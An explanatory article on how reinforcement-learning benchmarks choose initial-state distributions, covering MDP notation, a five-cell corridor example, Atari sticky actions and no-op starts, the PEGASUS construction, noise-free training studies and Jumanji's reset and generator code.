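# Customising initial-state distributions to test generalisation in reinforcement-learning benchmarks

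## Reinforcement-learning benchmarks and the initial state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers compare such programs on benchmarks, which are simulated tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as playing a video game, solving a maze, controlling a simulated robot or planning delivery routes. A program runs through a benchmark many times. The initial state is the complete condition of the simulation at the start of a run, including whatever the program cannot see. In a maze, it includes the walls and the starting square, and in a routing puzzle, it includes the map of customers. The benchmark's initial-state distribution specifies how likely each possible initial state is to be drawn.

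Some benchmarks let the user rewrite the code that samples the initial state. A researcher can then train an agent on one set of initial states and test it on another to find out whether it has learned a general skill or only the cases it practised on. For years, researchers usually trained and tested agents on the same game, often from the same initial state.

### Agents, states and episodes

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (always a single number) and moves to a new state.

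A state contains everything about the environment's past that affects its future. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less information than the state. In a card game, for example, the state includes the opponents' hands, which the agent can't see. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the link between the two as p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the environment is in state s. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that even the screen image of an Atari game is an observation rather than a state. A single frame of Pong, for instance, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

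A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each available action, given the state or observation, and the agent learns by changing these probabilities based on experience. An episode is one run from an initial state to an ending, such as a lost game or an expired time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms instead maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, although Castro points out that published Atari scores are undiscounted.

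In the textbook chapter, the environment resets when an episode ends, either to one standard starting state or to a sample from a standard distribution of starting states. Either way, the new episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In the chapter's pole-balancing example, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and the environment returns the pole to vertical after every fall.

### The Markov decision process

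A single Markov decision process (MDP) can describe all of this. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo et al., 2024), which introduces a suite of 22 environments, represents the MDP as (S, A, μ, P, R, γ).

- S is the set of all states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- μ is the initial-state distribution: μ(s) is the probability that an episode begins in state s.
- P holds the transition dynamics: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1, the environment is deterministic.
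- R is the reward function, which fixes the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps after the first one counts for γᵗ times its face value.

At the start of an episode, the environment draws a first state from μ, which it uses only once. Then, at every step until the episode ends, the policy π picks an action, R yields a reward, and P yields the next state.

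Now write v_π(s) for the expected return of policy π from state s. The overall score of the policy is an average of these values, weighted by how often episodes begin in each state:

J_μ(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · v_π(s)

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest average return over starting states. A state s whose starting probability μ(s) is zero can affect the score only if the policy reaches it from a starting state.

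Not everybody lists μ. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers use Atari games as a benchmark, define an MDP by its states, actions, transitions and rewards alone, and let it start from some state S₀. For pure theory the omission is harmless. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, some policy is best from every state at once, and it stays the best whatever μ is. But a learning agent has limited practice, and μ determines where it gets that practice. μ also determines which of its failures show up in the score. (The symbol varies too: Castro writes ρ₀ and Kirk and colleagues write p(s₀). Where training and testing differ, μ will stand for the training distribution and ρ for the testing one.)

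### A corridor of five cells

A simple example environment has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent's starting cell is drawn from μ, which can cover cells 1 to 4. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a move left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and the episode ends after 20 moves if the agent has not reached cell 5. The agent sees the number of its cell, so its observation is the same as the state. Moves always work as intended, so P is deterministic. For now, γ is 1.

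Let μ put all its probability on cell 4. One move to the right earns the full reward, and an agent that tries both moves will soon find this out. A deterministic policy for the corridor is a list of four choices, one for each of cells 1 to 4, which makes 2⁴ = 16 policies. Eight of them go right in cell 4, and all eight get a perfect score. Only one of those eight ever reaches the reward from cell 1. The other seven turn left somewhere along the way and use up their 20 moves. Here are three of the eight:

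| Policy | Start in 4 | Start in 3 | Start in 2 | Start in 1 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right everywhere except in cell 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right in cell 4, left elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A benchmark that always starts in cell 4 can measure only the values in the "Start in 4" column. J_μ(π) then equals v_π(4), and none of these policies visits cells 1 to 3 after starting in cell 4. Running more test episodes doesn't help, because every episode repeats the same single step.

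An agent trained only from cell 4 may still learn what to do in the other cells. Most learning algorithms sometimes try random actions, and an agent that wanders left may well learn its way back. But it would score 1 from cell 4 whether or not it had learned this, so the score would not show the difference. A single start at cell 1 does test the whole corridor, because an agent must go right in all four cells to score 1. In most real games, no single path runs through every situation that matters, so one start cannot test them all.

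With discounting, a policy can have a lower return from a new start just because the reward is farther away. For example, when γ = 0.9, always going right is optimal from both cell 4 and cell 1, but the return is 1 from cell 4 and only 0.9³ = 0.729 from cell 1, where the reward arrives on the fourth move.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used a task close to a two-dimensional corridor. Each grid was five cells by five, with one goal cell worth +1, one lava cell worth −1 and a limit of 50 steps. Rewards and transitions followed the same rules on every grid and only the initial state differed, so the team could describe the whole collection as a single MDP with a distribution over initial states. They trained neural-network agents to convergence on one set of grids and tested them on another. No method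 solved every unseen grid. After training on 1,000 grids, the standard method, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the return of each action), still ended up in the lava on some unseen grids. The training and test grids came from the same distribution, which made this a milder challenge than the jump from cell 4 to cell 1.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the same agents and algorithms could have drastically different test performance even though all of them had reached the optimal reward in training. According to *Explore-Go* (2024), the choice of task affects only the starting state in several environments from the popular Procgen and Minigrid suites.

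### Why benchmarks trained and tested on the same game

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as captioned photographs, researchers routinely address this problem by setting some examples aside as a test set, training on the rest, and measuring performance on the test set. Both sets are usually drawn independently from the same source. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap in this setting as the average error on the test set minus the average error on the training set. (With returns instead of errors, the gap is training minus test.) They are wary of relying on the gap alone, since a program that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of zero.

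*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the best-known early benchmark, turned Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks. It calls training and evaluating on the same data poor practice, so the team tuned their algorithms' settings on five games and then ran the algorithms on fifty others. This split revealed that a method that picked out objects on the screen did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the fifty. Within each game, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on another 500 episodes of the same game, with learning switched off. The benchmark therefore tested algorithms on held-out games but never gave the learned policies a held-out test.

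Each emulated Atari game began in an identical state, and only the agent's actions determined what followed, partly because the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness for its games to use, as Machado and colleagues explain.

Another argument was that reinforcement learning did not need a held-out set. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues contrast the fixed data sets of supervised learning with simulators, which can produce unlimited data. An evaluator who fears that a policy has overfitted to old data can run fresh episodes. They worry more about designers who tune an algorithm to one environment. In their extreme case, an algorithm for the toy problem Mountain Car has the optimal policy built in and so beats every competitor that learns.

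The point about fresh data holds only when episodes differ. Atari had one initial state and a deterministic P, so a deterministic policy generated the same episode every time, and running it again produced no new data.

Whiteson and colleagues proposed sampling the test environment from a distribution, as in a helicopter task where each trial has a different, unknown wind. They add that one can treat the wind as a hidden part of the initial state. The family of environments then becomes a single environment with a wider initial-state distribution μ.

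Other researchers had good reasons not to use a separate test. One traditional aim of the field is an agent that keeps improving as it gathers experience, and Machado and colleagues recommended scoring agents on their last episodes of training for that reason. *ToyBox* (2018) accepts that overfitting is reasonable if an agent will only ever run in its training environment, but argues that claims about reasoning or generalisation need a real test. Sometimes a separate test isn't possible. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that someone about to control a physical system does not have other physical systems to try the agent on first. Games do not have this limitation, and OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which introduced the game CoinRun, compared evaluating agents in their training environments to testing on the training set.

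Atari benchmarks acquired a modest initial-state distribution. In their 2015 work on the deep Q-network, Mnih and colleagues began each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, from 0 to 30. Castro notes that 30 is still the default maximum in most implementations. The game starts slightly differently each time, but always within seconds of its original opening.

### Realistic randomness and distribution shift

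Bonnet and colleagues want a benchmark to be fast and flexible, and to let users scale its difficulty. They call a benchmark flexible if users can reproduce the features of realistic problems in it, such as "intrinsic stochasticity and distribution shift".

Intrinsic stochasticity is randomness in the environment itself, so that the same action in the same state can have different results. The corridor would have it if the floor were slippery and one step in ten failed. A delivery round in city traffic has a lot of it. Distribution shift is a difference between the probabilities in training and those in testing or use. It occurs when an agent trains from cell 4 and then has to start from cell 1, or when a routing program trains on evenly scattered customers and is then used in a town where they cluster. Wibowo and colleagues count the initial-state distribution as one of five places where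 a shift can arise, along with the observations, the execution of the policy, the transitions and the rewards.

A fixed start provides neither variation between episodes nor a shift between training and test. If μ puts all its probability on one state, episodes can differ only through P or the agent's own random choices. In the original Atari games P was almost deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Shift requires two different distributions, and a benchmark that always resets to the same state has only one. A researcher could move the test start by hand, for example from cell 4 to cell 2, but one result for one new cell is a poor basis for estimating how often the agent will fail across all the starts it may meet in use.

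Letting users choose the initial-state distribution μ meets the need for distribution shift, at least for shifts in where episodes begin. It only partly meets the need for realistic randomness, because in a deterministic game the environment adds no randomness after the initial state is drawn.

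## Randomness during an episode and randomness at its start

On a dry floor, an agent that starts in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor and moves right three times always reaches the reward in cell 5. On a slippery floor, where one step in ten fails, the same three moves reach it 73% of the time (0.9³). A random starting cell also makes episodes differ, but on a dry floor nothing is uncertain once the agent sees which cell it is in. A random start therefore tests whether a policy works from many places, while a slippery floor tests whether it can recover from a failed move.

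### Where chance can enter

Chance can enter an episode in five places, and the corridor could have all of them:

- **The initial state.** The environment draws the starting cell from μ.
- **The transitions.** A move to the right sometimes leaves the agent where it was.
- **The observations.** A faulty sensor sometimes shows cell 3 when the agent is in cell 2.
- **The rewards.** Cell 5 pays 2 or 0 on the toss of a coin instead of a certain 1.
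- **The agent's own choices.** The policy goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1.

Intrinsic stochasticity covers transitions and rewards, because both can differ when the agent takes the same action in the same state. Observation noise does not change the state but makes it harder to identify. The agent's own random choices are not part of the environment, and a researcher can switch them off for a test.

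Noise can also strike between the agent's choice and its execution. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a change to the transitions. Let C(ã | a) be the probability that the environment carries out action ã when the agent has chosen a. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with new transition probabilities:

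P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

If the corridor reverses one move in ten, choosing right in cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and to cell 2 with probability 0.1. Observation noise can't be included in P this way, because the agent no longer sees the state and has to estimate it from all its observations so far.

A fully deterministic game can look random for the same reason. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) gives the example of Kung Fu Master, where the screen always looks the same after the player beats a group of opponents, yet different opponents arrive next. The game's memory determines which opponents arrive, but the paper's predictor received only the last four frames, which don't contain that information.

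Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue in *STORI* that an agent that copes with one kind of randomness may not cope with another. They built several kinds into four Atari games and trained agents on each version. One agent, DreamerV3, learns to predict the game and practises on its own predictions. It averaged 60.7 points in standard Breakout, 13.8 when a block had a 25% chance of surviving a hit, and 8.7 when random actions replaced 30% of its choices. The standard score had a spread of 41.9 over three training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. In BankHeist, where the player robs banks in a series of cities, DreamerV3 largely avoided the added difficulty by staying near the city gates and moving between cities to loot nearby banks. A high score in a game with added randomness can therefore mean that the agent found a way to avoid most of it.

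### The Brute

The original Arcade Learning Environment had almost no built-in randomness. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes it as deterministic after start-up, when the emulator fills the console's memory with random values using a seed taken from the system clock. Fixing the seed makes the start repeatable too.

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how far an agent can get by exploiting determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered. In a deterministic game, trying an action once at a point in the tree is enough to establish its result there. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total reward, then replays it, occasionally making a random move to search for a better one. It uses the screens only to label places in the tree and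 learns nothing about how a ball or an enemy behaves, so it can't carry anything over to a new situation.

The team compared the Brute with DQN, the deep Q-network, on five games. Each agent played 50 million frames, and its score was the average over the last 100 training episodes. The Brute beat DQN by 6,909 to 3,501 in Asterix and by 1,432 to 673 in Space Invaders. It lost the other three, scoring 1.1 to DQN's 32.2 in Freeway. In a 2015 test under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

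### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions. At every time step, the environment repeats the previously executed action with probability ς, which they set to 0.25, and otherwise executes the agent's new action. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the probability of exactly k repeats before it takes effect is ςᵏ(1 − ς), which gives a 75% chance of no delay, 19% of a one-step delay and 5% of a two-step delay. (The formula printed in the paper swaps ς and 1 − ς.) The state now has to include the last executed action, since the next result depends on it.

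The noise was meant to defeat memorised sequences without making the games harder for other agents. The type of noise matters in Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life if it hops off the edge. Replacing actions with random ones could throw the character off at any moment. A random delay could force it to continue a hop that the agent had already cancelled. With sticky actions, the agent can send a do-nothing command before the character lands near the edge, and the old hop command will probably stop repeating in time.

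OpenAI's Gym software used random frame skips instead, so each action lasted three, four or five frames with equal probability. Machado and colleagues objected that the agent cannot respond to anything that happens during an action, and that it has perfect reaction time because each new action takes effect immediately.

They then repeated the five-game comparison with ς = 0.25. The table includes Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that they ran on hand-designed screen features.

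| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

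In Asterix, the Brute lost 96% of its score and DQN lost 11%. The Brute lost so much because a script with 20 changes of action runs exactly on time with probability 0.75²⁰, or about three times in a thousand. Otherwise, the Brute ends up in a part of its tree that it has rarely or never visited. DQN chooses each action from the current screen, so a late move has little effect on it.

Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That holds for DQN on these games, but Sarsa(λ)'s score fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Using *Dopamine*, a software package that turns sticky actions on by default, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow, but that Rainbow still scores higher.

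*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared Rainbow's scores with human world records. Rainbow's median score was 4.20% of the record in the original tests and 2.61% under Machado and colleagues' rules. Besides adding sticky actions, those rules gave the agent all 18 joystick actions and no longer ended training episodes when it lost a life, so sticky actions account for an unknown part of the drop.

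### No-op starts and human starts

Another way to disrupt memorised play is to change only where the episode begins. Mnih and colleagues did this with no-op starts, beginning each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions. With human starts, each episode begins at a position chosen at random from a set that a person reached while playing.

No-op starts and human starts both leave the agent in full control of its actions. Human starts also put it in very different situations, which a few seconds of no-ops can't do. But as Machado and colleagues point out, the game remains deterministic after the start, so algorithms like the Brute still do well. A maximum of 30 no-ops gives at most 31 starting states. The Brute then needs 31 good scripts instead of one, and it can often work out which to use from the first screens. In Freeway, no-ops make no difference.

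*Go-Explore* (2019) draws the same distinction between random no-ops, which prevent a single memorised run from solving a game, and sticky actions, which add randomness to every state. It used both, and the follow-up *First return, then explore* (2020) used both for all its scores.

Human starts have a further problem, because somebody has to choose the positions. The choice can favour one kind of agent, and it also changes what the scores mean. A full game of Pong allows 21 points, but an agent that starts late in the game can't score that many.

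A random start produces less variety than sticky actions because it offers so few possibilities. If the start could specify every later chance event, it could produce all the same variety.

### Moving all the chance to the start

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, showed how to do this for any MDP, including partially observable ones. They wanted to make policies easier to compare, but their construction also shows how randomness at the start of an episode relates to randomness during it. The construction has four steps.

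1. Write the environment as a function that contains no randomness. The function g(s, a, p) takes a state, an action and a number p between 0 and 1, and returns the next state. If p is uniformly random, the next state must have the right probabilities under P. For a transition that leads to state x with probability ⅓ and to state y otherwise, g returns x when p is at most ⅓ and y when it is higher.
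2. Before the episode begins, draw an initial state s from μ and a list of independent uniform numbers p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
3. Make the list part of the state. The new initial state is (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …).
4. At each step, use up the first number. Action a in state (s, p₁, p₂, …) leads to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …).

Every transition is now deterministic. The only randomness left in the environment is in the draw of the initial state.

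In theory the list of random numbers is infinite, but an episode with a time limit needs only as many numbers as it has random events. Ng and Jordan note that most simulators already call a random number generator internally, so the construction only makes those calls explicit. In practice a program can store a seed instead of the list, since the seed fixes every later draw. Jumanji's environments carry a random key in their state for this purpose.

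In the corridor, the agent takes three sticky steps, starting in cell 2 and always choosing right. The initial state records "left" as the last executed action, so that the first step has an action to repeat. If a step's draw is below 0.25, the agent repeats the last executed action. Otherwise, it executes the action it chose. The stored draws are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, so the full initial state is (cell 2, left, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90).

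| Step | Cell | Last action | Draw | Agent chooses | Environment executes | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | left | 0.10 | right | left | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | left | 0.60 | right | right | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | right | 0.90 | right | right | 3 |

The agent ends in cell 3 every time it starts from this state and makes these choices. Swapping the first two draws changes the list to 0.60, 0.10, 0.90. The first move then goes through and takes the agent to cell 3. The second draw repeats the last action, which is now "right", so the agent still moves right, and the third move reaches the reward in cell 5. The two episodes had different initial states in the enlarged environment, although someone watching only the cells would say that the agent had bad luck in the first and good luck in the second.

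For any policy that ignores the stored numbers, the probabilities of the visible states and the expected return are the same as before. So a benchmark whose users can change the initial-state distribution can, in principle, represent every kind of environmental randomness as a choice of initial state. This equivalence covers only probabilities and expected returns, so a learning agent may still find the noisy task harder than the quiet one.

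### Hidden draws and fixed seeds

The agent must not see the stored numbers. In a game where the agent bets on a fair coin and earns 1 for a correct guess, no policy can average more than 0.5. But if the observation includes the stored number that decides the flip, a policy can use it to score 1 every time. Ng and Jordan rule this out by definition, since their policies depend only on the original state s. In software, the random key can be stored in the state but must be left out of the observation.

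Hiding the random numbers from the agent does not prevent memorisation if the same few sequences recur. If the sticky corridor's generator restarts from one fixed seed in every training episode, actions still stick a quarter of the time, but at the same steps in each episode. A memorised list of moves then works perfectly again, as it did in the deterministic Atari games. Ten seeds produce at most ten of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sticking patterns in a 20-step episode, and an agent with memory can often tell from the first few moves which pattern it is in.

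Ng and Jordan deliberately reuse their lists of random numbers. They draw m initial states, each with its own list, and score every policy on these same m "scenarios", so no policy can score higher than another because of luckier draws. But a search through many policies may still settle on one that happens to suit those scenarios.

They prove how bad this can get with a small example. The agent takes one action and earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever it does, so every policy has a true value of 0. There are infinitely many actions, and each earns −1 on its own set of draws, with a total length of one half. Suppose the three scenarios again use the draws 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. One action earns −1 for draws from 0.15 to 0.55 and from 0.65 to 0.75, which have a total length of 0.5 and include none of the three. The policy that always takes this action scores a perfect 1 on these scenarios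 but averages 0 on fresh draws. For any finite number of scenarios, some action earns +1 on all of them.

None of these policies uses the draws, or even the state, to choose actions. The search memorises the sample by keeping whichever policy matches it. But the example needs infinitely many actions and a strange function g. With a simpler g, such as one where draws up to 0.5 are unlucky for every action, the problem disappears.

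Ng and Jordan also prove that, in environments with finitely many actions, a moderate number of scenarios gives a good estimate of how well every policy in a class performs, provided the class is simple enough. That number doesn't depend on how many states the environment has. In their main experiment, 30 scenarios were enough to train a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal one kilometre away. They repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides, the longest of which was about 1.07 km. Each policy was a simple formula over 15 features of the bicycle's state. A deep neural network can represent far more policies than that, so using 30 scenarios would do much less to prevent memorising.

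### Variation without shift

If training and testing both draw new random numbers with ς = 0.25, the test episodes will contain sequences of sticky steps that the agent never met in training. This variation isn't distribution shift, because each sequence has the same probability in training and in testing. An agent can therefore pass such a test without facing conditions that were unlikely in training.

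Raising ς to 0.5 for the test creates a shift, because long runs of repeated actions become much more common. Whether this is a shift in the transitions or in the initial state depends on what the state stores. The function g has changed if the state stores uniform numbers, whereas the initial-state distribution has changed if it stores a ready-made list of "stick" and "don't stick". Changing the odds of such hidden entries during training can itself be harmful, even when the agent never sees them.

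Training on ten fixed seeds and testing on fresh ones also produces a shift, even though ς stays at 0.25, because during training each of ten lists has a probability of one in ten and every other list has a probability of zero.

### Practising without the noise

The obvious way to prepare an agent for noise in use is to train it with the same noise. Toromanoff and colleagues require sticky actions in both training and testing because that is closer to realistic tasks. They say Go-Explore reached record scores on the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge by removing the randomness from training, which started a debate about whether benchmarks should allow this.

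Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, tested the obvious plan directly. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the strokes better in a calm hall than in the wind, even for an outdoor match. The team wrote simple grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, small enough to list every state and every transition probability. They then added random noise to the whole table of probabilities:

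P_δ(sⱼ | sᵢ, a) = (|S| · pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (|S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the original probability of moving from state i to state j, |S| is the number of states, and each δᵢⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a game with 1,000 states, a δ of 0.5 gives a previously impossible transition a probability of about 0.0005. Each change is tiny, but there are many of them, and in Pac-Man they made ghosts jump to distant squares.

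The team drew the noise once before each game. In Ng and Jordan's terms, the altered table is a hidden part of the initial state, and further chance events follow from it during play.

One group of agents trained in the noisy game and the other in the original game. Both were tested in the noisy game. The study covered 60 variants, with different grids, noise levels and behaviours for the ghosts and the opponent's paddle. Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two classic methods that keep a table with a value for each state-action pair. They trained for 1,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results over 500 agents.

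In many of the variants, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy tests than agents trained with it, at both noise levels and with both learning methods. In Pong and Breakout, they did at least as well. Strange jumps caused by the noise formula don't fully explain the effect, because the team also found it, by a smaller margin, with changes that make more sense as games, such as a Pong paddle that tends to follow the ball. MIT News describes another version, in which ghosts moved normally but went up and down more often than left and right.

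The size of the effect is hard to determine because Bono and colleagues show the differences as learning curves and give p-values below 0.001 but no table of score differences. With 500 agents in each group, even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. The study supports the claim that noise-free training can give better results, but it provides much less evidence of how much better.

They attribute the difference to exploration. For each variant, they measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had tried. This share was larger, on average, in the variants where the noise-trained agents did better. Bono told MIT News that, similarly, a tennis player who practises only the forehand indoors will struggle in an outdoor match that also demands a backhand. When both groups explore much the same situations, agents seem to learn what to do in them more easily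 in the noise-free game.

The paper also reports positive correlations between the difference in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). By the paper's definitions, these would mean that noise-free training gains more when exploration differs more, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation. The comparison between groups of variants therefore supports that explanation better.

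The effect must come from how agents learn with limited practice, since no policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game. When the same move leads to different results, a table-based agent needs many repetitions to average out the luck. The games were small, home-made versions, and most of the agents used tables. An appendix reports consistent results for DQN on the Pac-Man grids, with 50 agents trained for 10,000 episodes, but the paper still lists deep reinforcement learning and real-world environments as open questions.

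An independent experiment on a different kind of task gave similar results. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained two deep-learning agents to balance a pole on a cart, varying the noise in both training and testing. Agents trained with little or no noise nearly always did best, even in the noisier tests. Training with noisy observations reduced scores to almost zero. Pushes on the pole were a partial exception. In tests with strong pushes, agents trained with strong pushes did slightly better than those trained with somewhat weaker ones, but still worse than those trained without any.

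The cart-pole team doubled training from one to two million steps to check whether the noise-trained agents just needed more time, but this did not close the gap. The team trained all the agents from random initial states to improve performance, and tested them from a single fixed state. So the advantage of training without noise appeared even though the initial states varied during training.

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for the cause in the neural networks. Networks can overfit to what they see early in training and then lose some of their ability to learn from new data, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. Noise in the early samples would then have too much influence, even though noise that averages to zero should in principle cancel out over many samples.

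Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks. Mild observation noise badly hurt learning on the two harder tasks, while action noise caused a clear drop only at higher levels. Periodically resetting the networks' weights helped, and under observation noise it helped more as the noise increased. That fits the explanation, though in the worst case the agent's value estimates grew without limit, which is a more sudden kind of failure. On the easiest task, noise seemed to keep the networks adaptable. They did not test noise in the physics itself, which they left for later work, so their results bear only indirectly on the transition noise in the Pac-Man study.

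Noise in training can also help. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained AI agents that use software tools on behalf of a user, and exposed them to ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results. The agents improved in both noisy and clean tests. When the paper removed the noise from training, all four reported scores fell, one of them from 21.5 to 16. When it kept the noise but removed the method's control over how to inject it, the scores fell below those from training without noise, and the same score dropped to 13.25.

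## How reset functions and generators produce initial states

In benchmark code, μ is the distribution of the states returned by the reset function, which ends one episode and returns the initial state of the next. The code rarely lists the probabilities. To change μ, a researcher has to change the reset function or something it calls. This takes one line in some benchmarks and requires editing the game itself in others.

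### One reset call in Jumanji

Jumanji runs on JAX, a library for numerical computing on graphics processors and similar chips. In JAX, a function that needs random numbers must receive a key, which is a small array of integers made from a seed. The same key always yields the same numbers. As Bonnet and colleagues describe the design, a reset goes like this:

1. The user turns a seed, such as 0, into a key and passes the key to the reset function.
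2. In most environments, the reset function passes the key on to a generator.
3. The generator builds the complete initial state, such as the walls of a maze and the starting square. The state also includes a key, for random events during the episode and for the next reset.
4. The environment works out what the agent may see and packs it into a "timestep", together with a reward, a discount and a label marking the first step of an episode.
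5. The reset function returns the state and the timestep. The agent receives only the observation inside the timestep.

After a reset, the step function takes a state and an action and returns the next state and timestep. Neither the reset function nor the step function stores anything between calls, so the state must contain everything else that can affect the next step. The step function therefore gives the same result for the same state and action, whichever generator built the state. Changing the generator changes the initial-state distribution μ but not the transition function P or the reward function R.

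Changing only the generator makes a controlled experiment possible. If a trained agent then scores lower, the new initial states caused the drop, because nothing else has changed. In a game where the layout code also controls how the enemies move, a new layout might change their behaviour too, and the lower score would have two possible causes.

The separation has limits, because a generator can also set the size of the problem. Jumanji's Rubik's Cube generator takes the size of the cube and the number of random turns to apply to a solved one. Changing the number of turns changes only μ, but going from a 3×3 to a 4×4 cube also changes the state set S and action set A. Bonnet and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of several settings and scored it on the same setting. On the 3×3 cube, the score fell from 0.987 with three turns to 0.838 with five, 0.213 with seven and zero with nine.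 These scores therefore measure the difficulty of the initial states rather than generalisation to new ones.

### Two generators for the corridor

Implementing the five-cell corridor in the same style takes about twenty lines of code. The version below simplifies Jumanji's interface by returning the observation, reward and end-of-episode flag directly instead of in a timestep.

```python
import jax
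import jax.numpy as jnp

def anywhere(key):          # default generator: cells 1 to 4, equally likely
    return jax.random.randint(key, (), 1, 5)

def far_end(key):           # custom generator: cell 1 (90%) or cell 2 (10%)
    return jax.random.choice(key, jnp.array([1, 2]), p=jnp.array([0.9, 0.1]))

class Corridor:
    def __init__(self, generator=anywhere):
        self.generator = generator

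    def reset(self, key):
        key, start_key = jax.random.split(key)
        state = {"cell": self.generator(start_key), "moves": 0, "key": key}
        return state, state["cell"]

    def step(self, state, action):      # -1 is left, +1 is right
        cell = jnp.maximum(state["cell"] + action, 1)
        moves = state["moves"] + 1
        reward = jnp.where(cell == 5, 1, 0)
        done = (cell == 5) | (moves == 20)
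        new_state = {"cell": cell, "moves": moves, "key": state["key"]}
        return new_state, cell, reward, done

train_env = Corridor()
test_env = Corridor(generator=far_end)
state, observation = test_env.reset(jax.random.PRNGKey(0))
```

The agent observes only the cell. The state also holds a move counter for the 20-move limit and a random key in case someone makes the floor slippery, so that moves have random outcomes.

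Both environments use the same `step` code. A policy that always moves right scores 1 in both, while one that moves right everywhere except in cell 2 averages 0.5 in the training environment and 0 in the test environment.

The code also shows how a carelessly written generator can spoil a test. Suppose a user writes one that sometimes starts the agent in cell 5. The step function wasn't written to handle that start. It checks for the reward only after a move, so an agent that goes right lands in cell 6, which isn't supposed to exist, and keeps going right until its 20 moves run out. The best policy for the corridor then scores 0, even though the rules haven't changed.

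### Rules, stored levels and fixed starts

Jumanji's environments produce their initial states in very different ways. The last column of this table follows from the reset descriptions and ignores the stored random key.

| Environment | What a reset does | Possible starts |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Draws random coordinates for every city | Practically unlimited |
| Minesweeper | Hides 10 mines in a 10×10 grid | About 17 trillion |
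| Rubik's Cube, three turns | Turns a solved 3×3 cube three times at random | At most 5,832 |
| 2048 | Puts one tile, a 2 or a 4, on a 4×4 board | 32 |
| Sokoban | Picks a stored level | 900,000 |
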